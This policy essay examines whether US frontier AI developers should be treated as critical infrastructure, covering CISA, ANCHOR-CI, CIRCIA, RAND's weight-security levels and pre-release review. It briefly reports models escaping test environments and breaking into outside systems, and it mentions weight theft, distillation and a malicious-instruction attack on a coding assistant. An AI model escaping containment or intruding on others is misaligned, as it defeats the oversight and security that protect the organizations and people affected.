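# Should Frontier AI Developers Be Treated as Defense-Relevant Information Infrastructure?

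## What the question means and where the law stands

Frontier model developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Millions of people now ask these companies' chatbots about wars, elections and foreign governments, as they once used search engines and newspapers. Some governments therefore publish material partly in the hope that AI models will learn from it or cite it. If a government tries to change what a chatbot tells millions of people, who is responsible for stopping it, and with what powers?

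In the United States, protecting AI models from outside influence is, for now, mostly left to the developers. They choose the training data, write the rules for the model's behavior and decide which websites it may consult. Some policy groups and industry lobbyists want the federal government to share this work by designating AI as critical infrastructure, a legal category that already covers dams, hospitals and nuclear plants. Opponents argue that a government involved closely enough to protect a developer's model could also pressure the developer. Judging between these positions requires knowing how outsiders can influence a model and what the designation would mean for a company.

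### How an outsider can reach a model

A chatbot's answer depends on pretraining, post-training and, often, retrieval. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and the process adjusts its weights (the numbers that make it up) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model's output on a border dispute depends on how people have written about the dispute and how much, so a government can change what the model learns by publishing a great deal on the subject. New text has no effect until a developer trains on it. The effect is also hard to reverse, because a developer cannot remove one publisher's influence from finished weights and must either correct the model afterwards or exclude the publisher from the next model's training data.

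In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers by giving it sample replies, grading its attempts and training it toward the better ones. The model's tone, refusals and handling of contested politics come largely from this stage. A foreign government can't easily influence it. It would need an agent on the staff, a hold over a contractor who writes or grades replies, or leverage over the company through law, contracts or access to a market. For an American developer, the government with the most leverage of that kind is its own. This raises the worry of state capture, in which a company depends so heavily on a government that it puts that government's interests ahead of its users'.

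In retrieval, the system searches the web while answering and bases its reply on pages it finds, without changing the model's weights. To influence the reply, a government needs only a page that the search finds, which is easiest to arrange in a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists. The effect can appear soon after publication, and it ends when the developer blocks the site or better pages displace it. Researchers have begun to measure how much states gain by publishing such pages.

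### Theft, sabotage and slant

A hostile government might want to steal a model, disable it or slant it, and the defenses against each have little in common. Stealing a model means copying its weights, which lets the thief run it and train away its refusals without the developer's consent. Disabling a model means cutting off the service with a cyberattack or explosives. In spring 2026, the security executive Matt Wyckhouse pointed out to ClearanceJobs, a careers and news site for people with security clearances, that reported Iranian drone strikes had already hit cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Slanting a model means changing what it tells people while it otherwise works normally, so users and the developer may never notice.

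Encryption, access controls and staff vetting protect against theft, while spare data centers and backups protect against sabotage. These measures don't stop a developer's crawler (the program that collects web pages) from routinely picking up an article that a state news agency has posted openly on its own website. This involves no break-in and usually no illegal act. Slant that needs no intruder is the harder problem, because ordinary security also defends against an intruder who could tamper with the training data or with the instructions the model receives.

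### The statutory definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and the definition is codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c. It covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The word "virtual" leaves room for software and presumably for model weights, but "incapacity or destruction" is harder to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for Congress, ties the wording's focus on assets, and its use of the consequences of losing them to measure their importance, to the counterterrorism concerns of its time. The briefing traces the idea back to theorists of strategic bombing between the world wars, who hoped to find the industrial targets whose loss would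 bring victory with relatively little force. A disabled AI service fits this idea well if enough of the country depends on it. A stolen model fits less well because the owner's copy still runs, and a slanted model hardly fits at all because nothing has stopped working.

This weakens the case for designation less than it may seem to, because the definition only determines which assets count. Once an asset counts, the government can protect it against other threats too. A 2003 presidential directive told agencies to guard against efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" critical infrastructure, and "exploit" is broad enough to cover theft and perhaps slanted output. Still, a developer would qualify because of the harm an outage would do, while the people most worried about foreign propaganda are concerned about a model that is running normally.

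What counts as critical has also varied widely. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security's database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. A stricter list had 1,404 entries in May 2021. Even then, CISA, the federal agency that runs the program, and others told Congress's auditors that the results were of little use, so being listed has not always brought much protection.

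### Sectors, lead agencies and voluntary duties

The government mostly handles critical infrastructure by sector. Presidential directives define 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services, communications and information technology. Each has a lead agency, formally called its Sector Risk Management Agency. The Energy Department leads for energy and the Treasury for financial services. The lead agency gets to know the companies, passes on warnings and assesses the sector's risks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the whole system and is the lead agency for eight sectors.

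These agencies already deal with AI, but mainly as something that infrastructure companies use. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the AI risk assessments that lead agencies had to write for their sectors and asked Homeland Security to close gaps in its guidance for those assessments. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also examine AI inside American infrastructure and find that adoption is moving faster than safeguards. Whether AI developers are themselves infrastructure is a separate but related question, because the more hospitals and utilities rely on a handful of models, the better the companies behind those models fit the 2001 definition.

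Most dealings between companies and these agencies are voluntary. Private owners hold much of the infrastructure, and federal plans depend on their willingness to join in, spend money and report attacks that may embarrass them. In return they get help, often for free. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence among the benefits of designation. Designation alone does not subject a company to licensing, inspections or fines. Binding duties come from other laws. Large power companies, for example, must meet mandatory cybersecurity standards because Congress gave federal energy regulators authority over the reliability of the grid in 2005. Designation can still matter later, because Congress often incorporates the 2001 definition into new statutes by reference. A company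 that welcomes designation for the free help may therefore face obligations years later.

Voluntary cooperation also needs legal protection. Companies used to talk to the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which could meet privately because it was exempt from open-meeting rules. In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished it. The oil and gas industry then stopped passing on its cyber working group's findings, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD 2026). A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived in the summer of 2026 and gave the government more control. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that CISA now has authority over who takes part, whereas companies and lead agencies had previously chosen their own representatives. This change may matter little to a water utility,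 but it matters more to a company whose product talks to the public about politics.

### Security duties and content control

Security duties are obligations to protect systems, model weights and data, and to report incidents. Content control is any state power over a model's training material or its answers. A rule that developers must restrict who can copy the weights, or must report a break-in within three days, is clearly a security duty. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots to its public to keep the output in line with "core socialist values", which is clearly content control.

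For less obvious cases, a workable test is whether an inspector could check compliance without judging what the model ought to say. An inspector can confirm that a company logs every change to its training data without taking a position on political questions such as Taiwan's status. But a rule that developers must keep foreign propaganda out of the training data operates as content control, even if its purpose is security, because someone has to decide which articles are propaganda.

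Threat-intelligence sharing, the exchange of information about attackers and their methods, can be either advice or pressure. A federal agency might give a developer a list of websites that a foreign intelligence service runs. The list may be accurate, and the developer may be free to ignore it. But if the government is also a large customer, or has a say over the release of the developer's next model, the list will carry more weight than ordinary advice. In the United States, the First Amendment leaves the government little room to dictate content openly, so this kind of informal pressure is the more likely danger. It is also harder to detect and to challenge in court.

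### The position in December 2026

The United States has no critical infrastructure sector for AI, and no designation covers frontier developers as a class. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) reported for the progressive magazine *The American Prospect* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called in August for an AI sector led by CISA, and that industry groups were still lobbying in late November. The advocacy group wants the president to act by national security memorandum, which would not need a vote in Congress. Boguslaw's sources expect designation to be used largely to monitor the industry's critics, with companies and federal law enforcement sharing information more freely. That is a prediction about how officials would use the status, and the statutory definition itself confers no surveillance power.

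In April, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a narrower question, whether to make data centers a critical infrastructure sector. Representative Andy Ogles complained that the present framework does not settle which agency is responsible for them. Jacob Krell, one of the security specialists ClearanceJobs consulted afterwards, described a Washington habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it".

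CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has shown little enthusiasm for the idea. In GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he calls the infrastructure behind AI, such as data centers and communications networks, "probably critical", but treats AI itself as a product of that infrastructure rather than part of it. Andersen also wants CISA to focus on the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm rather than on whole sectors. He argued in March, according to CyberScoop, that working relationships should matter more than formal designations in deciding which agency leads. If that approach lasts, a new sector would bring less than its advocates hope. It may also be unnecessary. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so a developer could be added to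 the information technology sector, for example, without creating an AI sector.

CISA's capacity is also in doubt. The agency has lost about a third of its workforce since early 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It never replaced its chief AI officer, and it did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, when other agencies did. It has had no Senate-confirmed director in President Trump's second term. CyberScoop's *Nick Andersen* page reports that Trump has chosen Michael LoSapio, of the data company Palantir, for the post. LoSapio may face resistance.

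The White House has meanwhile based its AI policy largely on cooperation with industry. Trump's order of 2 June, which also covers cybersecurity (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Lawfare, 2026), rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of models and sets up a voluntary framework for developers instead (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*). On 29 September the administration announced an accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance again favored working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The same day Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

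That explains the name of the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A month later, CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's task force, and experts said the agency's absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

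"Voluntary" is already a loose description. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer* on 4 December, reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release. The SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with legal power to block dangerous models, but none has passed.

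### The four positions

Supporters of designation would make frontier developers a critical infrastructure sector, or part of an existing one, with a lead agency and access to federal help. Advocates of defense-style control would go further and treat them more like weapons contractors, with binding rules on weights, staff and model releases. Under a more limited proposal, Congress would impose specific security duties, such as protecting weights and reporting break-ins, without any designation. Those who want to limit the government's role would leave protection mainly to the companies and independent researchers, because they fear that a government with power over a developer could interfere with what its models tell people.

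## The case for designating AI developers as critical infrastructure

The fullest argument for designation is *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper that Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026. It asks the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. It argues that government offices, banks, power companies and software firms increasingly rely on AI built on models from a handful of companies, and that those companies cannot hold off a hostile government by themselves.

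The proposed sector is much wider than frontier developers. It covers every organization and facility whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI: model developers with their weights and testing tools, data centers, designers and makers of AI chips, and platforms that deliver models to customers. Power lines and fiber cables built for an AI data center also count, while ordinary ones stay in the energy and communications sectors. Much of the paper's evidence therefore concerns chips, electricity and cables, and it supports protecting developers only to the extent that they need these.

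### Many products, few models

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt and build into their own products. A hospital's records software, a bank's customer service line and a utility's coding assistant may all run on the same model. If that model has a flaw, all three products inherit it, and the hospital, bank and utility may not know that they share it. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "algorithmic monoculture", when many decision-makers rely on one model and so tend to fail together. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the leading models were trained on substantially overlapping data, so a customer who switches developers may still have the same flaw.

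The case for designation is stronger for tampering than for outages. When one developer's service goes down, a customer with a second supplier can switch, and a careful hospital would have one. Switching doesn't help if the same poisoned web pages went into every developer's training data. The paper's best example is a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The attacker slipped malicious instructions into the software package around the model, without altering the model itself, and the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The attack shows how widely one corrupted AI product can spread, but the paper offers no case in which a corrupted foundation model has done the same.

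### Outside the company's walls

The paper acknowledges that frontier developers have good commercial reasons to guard their secrets from competitors, criminals and disloyal staff, but argues that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". Developers depend on chip networks, electrical equipment and internet exchange points that they usually don't control. The chips that train a large model work in sync, and losing 0.1 percent of the data packets that pass between them can stall the run. They draw their electricity through large transformers, which often stand in lightly guarded substations and can take months or even years to replace. Their traffic reaches the public through a small number of exchange points.

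Foreign governments have already searched for such weak points. In April a witness from the think tank FDD (2026) told the House Committee on Homeland Security about Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese state hackers broke into American transportation networks, energy grids and water utilities and lay dormant there in preparation for a future crisis. A developer can't search a utility's network for intruders, and it doesn't normally see the classified reporting that would reveal them. It also bears only its own losses in an attack, not those of the hospitals and utilities that depend on its model, so it will tend to spend less on security than the country as a whole would want.

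The Energy Department already leads for the power grid, including its substations, and would continue to do so with or without a designated AI sector. A new lead agency could add knowledge of which substations and cables matter most to AI, which the Energy Department may not have.

Preventing theft of the models is a better example of a job that nobody is responsible for. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND, which the paper cites, identified 38 distinct ways of stealing model weights and found that defending against the most capable states would take research that hardly anyone is doing. Attackers can also copy a model without touching its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers, a technique called distillation. One company may see only part of such a campaign, so pooling evidence helps. The White House reached the same conclusion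 in April 2026, when its science office described "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation and told agencies to share information with developers, without designating them critical infrastructure.

### CISA's four-part test

In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the list of critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA responded with a nonbinding framework for advising the president on new candidates. A candidate must be a group of assets or systems that serve a common function, and disrupting it would have to cause debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Existing rules and institutions must also fall short in managing its risks, and the sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

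Frontier developers easily meet the condition of a common function, since a few companies do much the same thing in much the same way. The paper's full sector meets it less easily. A chip factory, a data center landlord and a model developer face different hazards, and many of these companies already belong to the information technology or manufacturing sectors. Supporters can reply that the existing sectors suit them badly. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology firms often support several sectors without fitting naturally into any. But this is a reason to give developers a suitable sector, and one made up of developers and the facilities that hold their model weights would do that without including chip factories.

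To show debilitating harm, Americans for Responsible Innovation relies mostly on evidence of use. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young, 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees said they used AI several times a week or daily. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools every day. Heavy use is not the same as dependence, though. Losing a chatbot for a day slows an office down, while losing electricity for a day may put people in danger. The paper also cites banks' use of AI to detect fraud for over a decade and security software that scanned logs for anomalies in the 1990s, but those systems are older than today's frontier models and would keep running if every frontier developer closed.

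The military evidence is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon has made Maven, a targeting and command system built by Palantir, a permanent program, and American forces used AI tools for real-time targeting in the war with Iran. Losing a model during a campaign could lead to deaths. Still, the Pentagon buys these tools and can write security terms into its contracts, so this evidence is at least as relevant to defense procurement as to a civilian designation. The strongest argument for debilitating harm concerns the risk a few years from now. Reliance on AI for writing code and defending networks is growing quickly, and a government that waited until an outage was catastrophic would have to plan its response during the outage.

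The governance gap was wider in August than it is now. Since then the White House has set up the Super Intelligence Force, agreed an accord with the industry and begun to review models before release. In October CISA and the National Security Agency led a group of agencies in publishing security guidance for frontier developers. The guidance is the government's most detailed on keeping models inside sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, but it is voluntary, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Opponents of designation can argue that the government is managing the risk by other means. Supporters can answer that most of these arrangements depend on goodwill and could end with a change of staff, and that advice on sandboxes leaves companies largely responsible for preventing the theft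 of weights. The supporters' argument is stronger, but if the gap is a lack of binding rules, designation doesn't fill it, because designation alone imposes no obligations.

Frontier developers are few, rich and already in regular contact with the White House, so they have less need of an agency to coordinate them than a thousand small water utilities do. But they are fierce rivals with little wish to tell each other about their break-ins, and a neutral agency could collect the reports and pass on the lessons without naming the victim. The benefit would depend on CISA's capacity. The agency had already lost staff when the president's budget for next year proposed cutting it by up to $707 million and 766 posts, according to Axios. The direction may since have changed, because *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) found the agency close to a large round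 of hiring in September. New recruits will need time to learn the work, and people who understand both intrusion and model training are scarce everywhere.

Considered on their own, frontier developers meet the common-function condition and narrowly meet the governance-gap condition. It is plausible but unproven that they meet the other two.

### Space and the bioeconomy

The federal government has rejected proposed sectors on similar grounds. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that carried on the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, recommended making space systems a sector because hostile states had attacked and spied on them, other sectors depended on them, and they had unusual technical features. CISA had also proposed assessing the bioeconomy, the industries that make drugs, materials and fuels from living things, as a possible sector. President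 Biden's memorandum of April 2024, which renewed the sector system, added neither. Senior officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not "make sense", and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that neither objection applies to AI. It says that regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission already oversaw space companies, whereas no comparable authority oversees AI. It also says that poisoned training data, stolen weights and a few shared foundation models have no parallel in other sectors.

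The claim about regulators is mostly right, since no statute gives any agency a general power over frontier models. But the officials quoted in the paper turned space down for a different reason, which was that it ran through many sectors. The paper's main argument is that AI runs through all of them, so on this point the precedent counts against an AI sector, at least one as broad as the paper proposes. A narrow sector of frontier developers would fare better, because the companies can be listed and none is simply part of the power or transport industry.

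The claim that AI developers face distinctive threats is half right. Data poisoning, or tampering with the text a model learns from, is new. Weight theft, however, looks like a more expensive version of the source code theft that software companies have long faced, along with corrupted updates. Cloud computing is also concentrated in a few firms. The government relies on the existing information technology sector to address both the threats to software and the concentration in cloud computing.

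### What would follow from designation

The process would begin with a presidential memorandum naming a lead agency. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it has experience with other sectors and the authority to coordinate across departments, which would be necessary for a technology used in finance, energy and government services. The agency would then have to decide which companies to include. The paper suggests that CISA and NIST sort AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, where customers use them and how much harm they could do.

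The lead agency's findings on the sector's risks would then feed into the National Risk Management Plan, which goes to the president every two years. The agency would also identify what federal policy calls Systemically Important Entities, the companies whose failure would hurt the whole country, so that they get priority when help is limited. This tool probably suits frontier developers best. It applies to individual companies, which fits the CISA acting director's preference for protecting particular systems over whole sectors.

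A designated company could ask for help keeping its services running during an attack and for access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal program that monitors networks for weaknesses. This would add to the incident response and threat warnings that every sector can get. The paper also recommends that the intelligence agencies write formal estimates of the threats to AI companies and share what the law allows. This may be worth more to a frontier developer than free software, because a company like OpenAI can buy any security product on the market but not an intercepted message in which a foreign service discusses its network.

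The paper says designation would also impose duties by bringing AI companies under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains that the law requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements take effect only when CISA issues a final rule saying who must report what. CISA missed its September target and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still there on 10 November, so at that date the law did not require any company to report anything. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its incident reporting form to ask for more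 detail on attackers' techniques.

Whether designation would trigger the reporting duty is less clear than the paper suggests. Covington notes that the law covers companies in the 16 sectors that a 2013 presidential directive established. A seventeenth sector created by a later memorandum would not be on that list, and the government might have to amend the rule or the statute to include it. Large developers may already be covered, however. CISA's 2024 draft rule covered most companies above small-business size in any of the 16 sectors, including information technology. If the final rule does the same, OpenAI and Anthropic could have to report break-ins without any designation.

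CIRCIA also treats the company as the victim. In 2026 some frontier models escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. In a case like that, the duty to report would most naturally fall on the organization the model attacked, if that organization was in a covered sector, and the developer could stay silent. An article that a state news agency publishes to influence a model would not count as an incident.

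The paper's list ends with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and pay for new production capacity. A lead agency could use it to speed up deliveries of transformers or chips. The president can invoke the act without a designation, but designation would make its use for AI easier to justify, because the act's definition of national defense has included the protection of critical infrastructure since 2003. The government could also use the act to claim a developer's computing capacity ahead of its customers, a risk that companies should weigh against the free services.

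Some of the paper's proposals would need Congress to act. Congress would set up a CISA task force to audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centers and develop enforceable standards. It would also fund security research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. These measures would do more to prevent theft than the designation would.

### Two former officials and the problem of an owner

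Two former officials who ran parts of the current critical infrastructure system told CyberScoop they expect it to cover AI developers. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security now at a federal contractor, thinks at least frontier models will one day be covered, through either a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government to eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data center operators.

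They are much less optimistic about how the process would go. Hayden predicts a turf war over which agency leads, like the one he saw over space, where he compared the task to "trying to find an owner". Every other department with a claim has to accept the lead agency before the document can move forward. The Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken a larger part in AI policy under Trump, so CISA, which is not on the White House's AI task force, may have to compete with stronger agencies for the lead role.

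Kolasky worries about what the winner would inherit. He told the outlet that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they work, so telling a new sector to function like the others would give it very little guidance. An AI sector that worked as well as the best of them would give developers a trusted place to share evidence of attacks, while a poor one would offer little more than council meetings and an unread plan.

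### A seat without a new sector

ANCHOR-CI (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure) replaced the old partnership council on 1 July 2026 and may make the dispute over a new sector unnecessary. It has separate councils for established sectors, threats that cut across sectors, industries that don't fit a single sector, and regions. AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* reports that members can come from emerging industries. A frontier developer could therefore join in several ways. CISA's director could add it to the information technology sector, or CISA could set up an industry council for AI. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA employee, suggests a cross-sector council on AI threats.

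This route is fast, needs no agreement between departments and could begin with three or four companies, but it gives them less than designation would. A seat on a council lets them meet privately with officials, but it doesn't by itself create an AI lead agency, a sector plan or a place in the national risk assessment. The arrangement lapses after two years unless Homeland Security renews it.

It also offers less protection than it appears to. ANCHOR-CI keeps the exemption from the federal law on open meetings, and FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) concludes from this that the old system's legal protections survive. Smart Cities Dive, however, reports that the liability protections are gone, and quotes Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's information-sharing body, saying that legal exposure often keeps companies from sharing details of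 sensitive incidents. The CyberScoop commentary adds that holding meetings in private does not exempt the records from the Freedom of Information Act. Lawyers for a developer deciding whether to disclose that someone may have copied its weights would ask about liability first.

CISA now controls membership and can remove members. FDD sees some merit in more central control, because CISA could convene people quickly and bring in the companies whose failure would matter most, which the old self-selecting councils did not always do. Kolasky was more guarded in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The notice that set up ANCHOR-CI doesn't explain how the director will choose members, and he wants consistent processes so that a company's place doesn't depend on being in favor with an agency or administration. FDD recommends publishing eligibility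 rules and letting sectors nominate their own people. Both would be easy to adopt, and they are important for companies that may have to disagree with the government in public.

### The British version

The United Kingdom has already designated one part of the AI supply chain, data centers, as critical national infrastructure. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, made the designation in September 2024, the first addition since space and defense in 2015. A dedicated team of officials watches for threats to data centers, gives operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's main cyber defense agency, and coordinates the emergency services if something goes wrong. Binding duties came separately, in a bill introduced in November 2025 that extends the country's cybersecurity regulations to larger data centers. Operators must send a first report within 24 hours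 of a significant incident and a fuller one within 72.

The choice avoids several of the American difficulties. Data centers share a function, a government can count them, and one department already dealt with them. British policy also uses a broader definition, which covers the "loss or compromise" of infrastructure and the integrity of a service as well as its availability, so tampering fits more easily than it does under the American wording. And since Britain has treated space as critical for a decade, the American refusal to do so in 2024 seems to reflect how Washington divides its work more than how much satellites matter.

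The British approach protects a developer only as a user of a designated data center. Guards, backup power and a direct line to the cyber agency help keep model weights safe there, but they do not stop an employee from copying the weights at the office, a contractor from corrupting the training data, or a rival from distilling the model through its public interface. A similar designation in the United States would cover the data centers, many owned by other companies, where OpenAI and Anthropic run their models, but not the developers themselves.

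## The case for defense-style security and licensing

Designation would give frontier developers a lead agency and free help, but it would not oblige them to guard their model weights or show anyone a model before release. Some politicians and policy researchers think this is far too weak, because they see a frontier model as closer to a weapon or a stock of nuclear material than to a utility. The government protects a power station by keeping it running, because the harm comes from an outage. These critics worry more about a model working for the wrong person, so they want the government to treat it as it treats weapons, by restricting who can have it, checking the safeguards in advance and punishing suppliers who hide defects.

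The comparison became stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. Supporters of strict control also cite incidents later that year, when several companies' models entered outside organizations' systems during tests.

Model weights are in one respect harder to protect than uranium, which is heavy, gives off radiation, and is noticeably missing once stolen. A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and no government can recover every copy. Safeguards therefore have to prevent the theft. The comparison is weaker when it comes to use. A warhead has one lawful owner, while the same model may help a student with an essay and a criminal with a break-in, and rules strict enough to stop the criminal will probably burden the student too.

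### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND study that counted 38 ways of stealing weights also defined five security levels. A company's level depends on the strongest attacker its defenses would probably stop, and RAND specified a rough size and budget for each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough means of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
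| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

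A well-run technology company that follows good practice reaches about level two. At level three, the company must treat its own employees as possible thieves, keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and let very few people copy them. Level five assumes an attack by a government willing to spend a hundred times as much as the attacker at level four, recruit staff inside the company and tamper with equipment before it arrives.

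RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach level five. It expected the research to take about five years and thought the companies would need help from the national security agencies. Its proposals included networks with no outside connection, hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave the building. Data limits work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Copying a terabyte of weights through a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take almost twelve days, during which guards might notice. The same connection could carry text replies to several thousand users at once.

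A rich company can buy much of this, but it can't buy classified intelligence, and it can't easily test its defenses against an attacker as strong as the one it fears. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, can help with both. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights. Participation would be voluntary.

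No outside body appears to have published a current rating of the leading developers on RAND's scale, but the companies' own policies describe their security goals. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the protection of weights among their shared elements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) matches its security recommendations to RAND's levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state programs that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly level three, though it is a goal stated more than a year ago rather than a test result.

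Outsiders have no reliable way to check such claims, as Brundage et al. (2026) argue, and events in 2026 give some reason to doubt them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, reports that an unauthorized group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release in April. The month before, a badly configured publishing system had revealed the model's existence early, and the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they were ordinary lapses of a kind that level two or three should prevent. They suggest that developers have basic security work to do well before they need the NSA's help.

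### Hazard levels, resident examiners and penalties

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November, applies the weapons comparison most directly. It names no author or issuing body, so its political weight is hard to judge. It criticizes the current system, in which developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

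Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI model, with required safeguards at each level. It would be based on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

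A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Officials can't measure a model's danger this directly, so they have to infer it from tests, which may miss an ability that appears only when a user phrases a request differently or connects the model to new tools. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises a similar problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, whose audits and purchasing rules depend on methods that don't exist yet. A hazard scale written in six months would probably rely on rough proxies at first, and agencies would have to revise it often.

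Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as bank examiners work inside the largest banks. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check the safeguards during development. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions, so they could do their job without judging what a model ought to say. The scheme would therefore do little about a model that has absorbed a foreign government's propaganda, because the hazard scale does not cover slant. Examiners could still catch an intruder who altered the training data.

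The penalties are narrower than the proposal's introduction implies. Contractors that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems could face civil liability for the resulting harm. These rules come under the heading of defense AI, and it is unclear whether they would cover a company that hid a flaw in a consumer chatbot. The proposal also leaves open whether an examiner could stop a release, so it is closer to permanent inspection than to licensing.

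### Executive Order 14409 and review before release

The federal government already reviews some models before release under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order, which Trump issued on 2 June, told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", organizations that get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses. The government and the developer choose the partners together.

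The length of the review was negotiated. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

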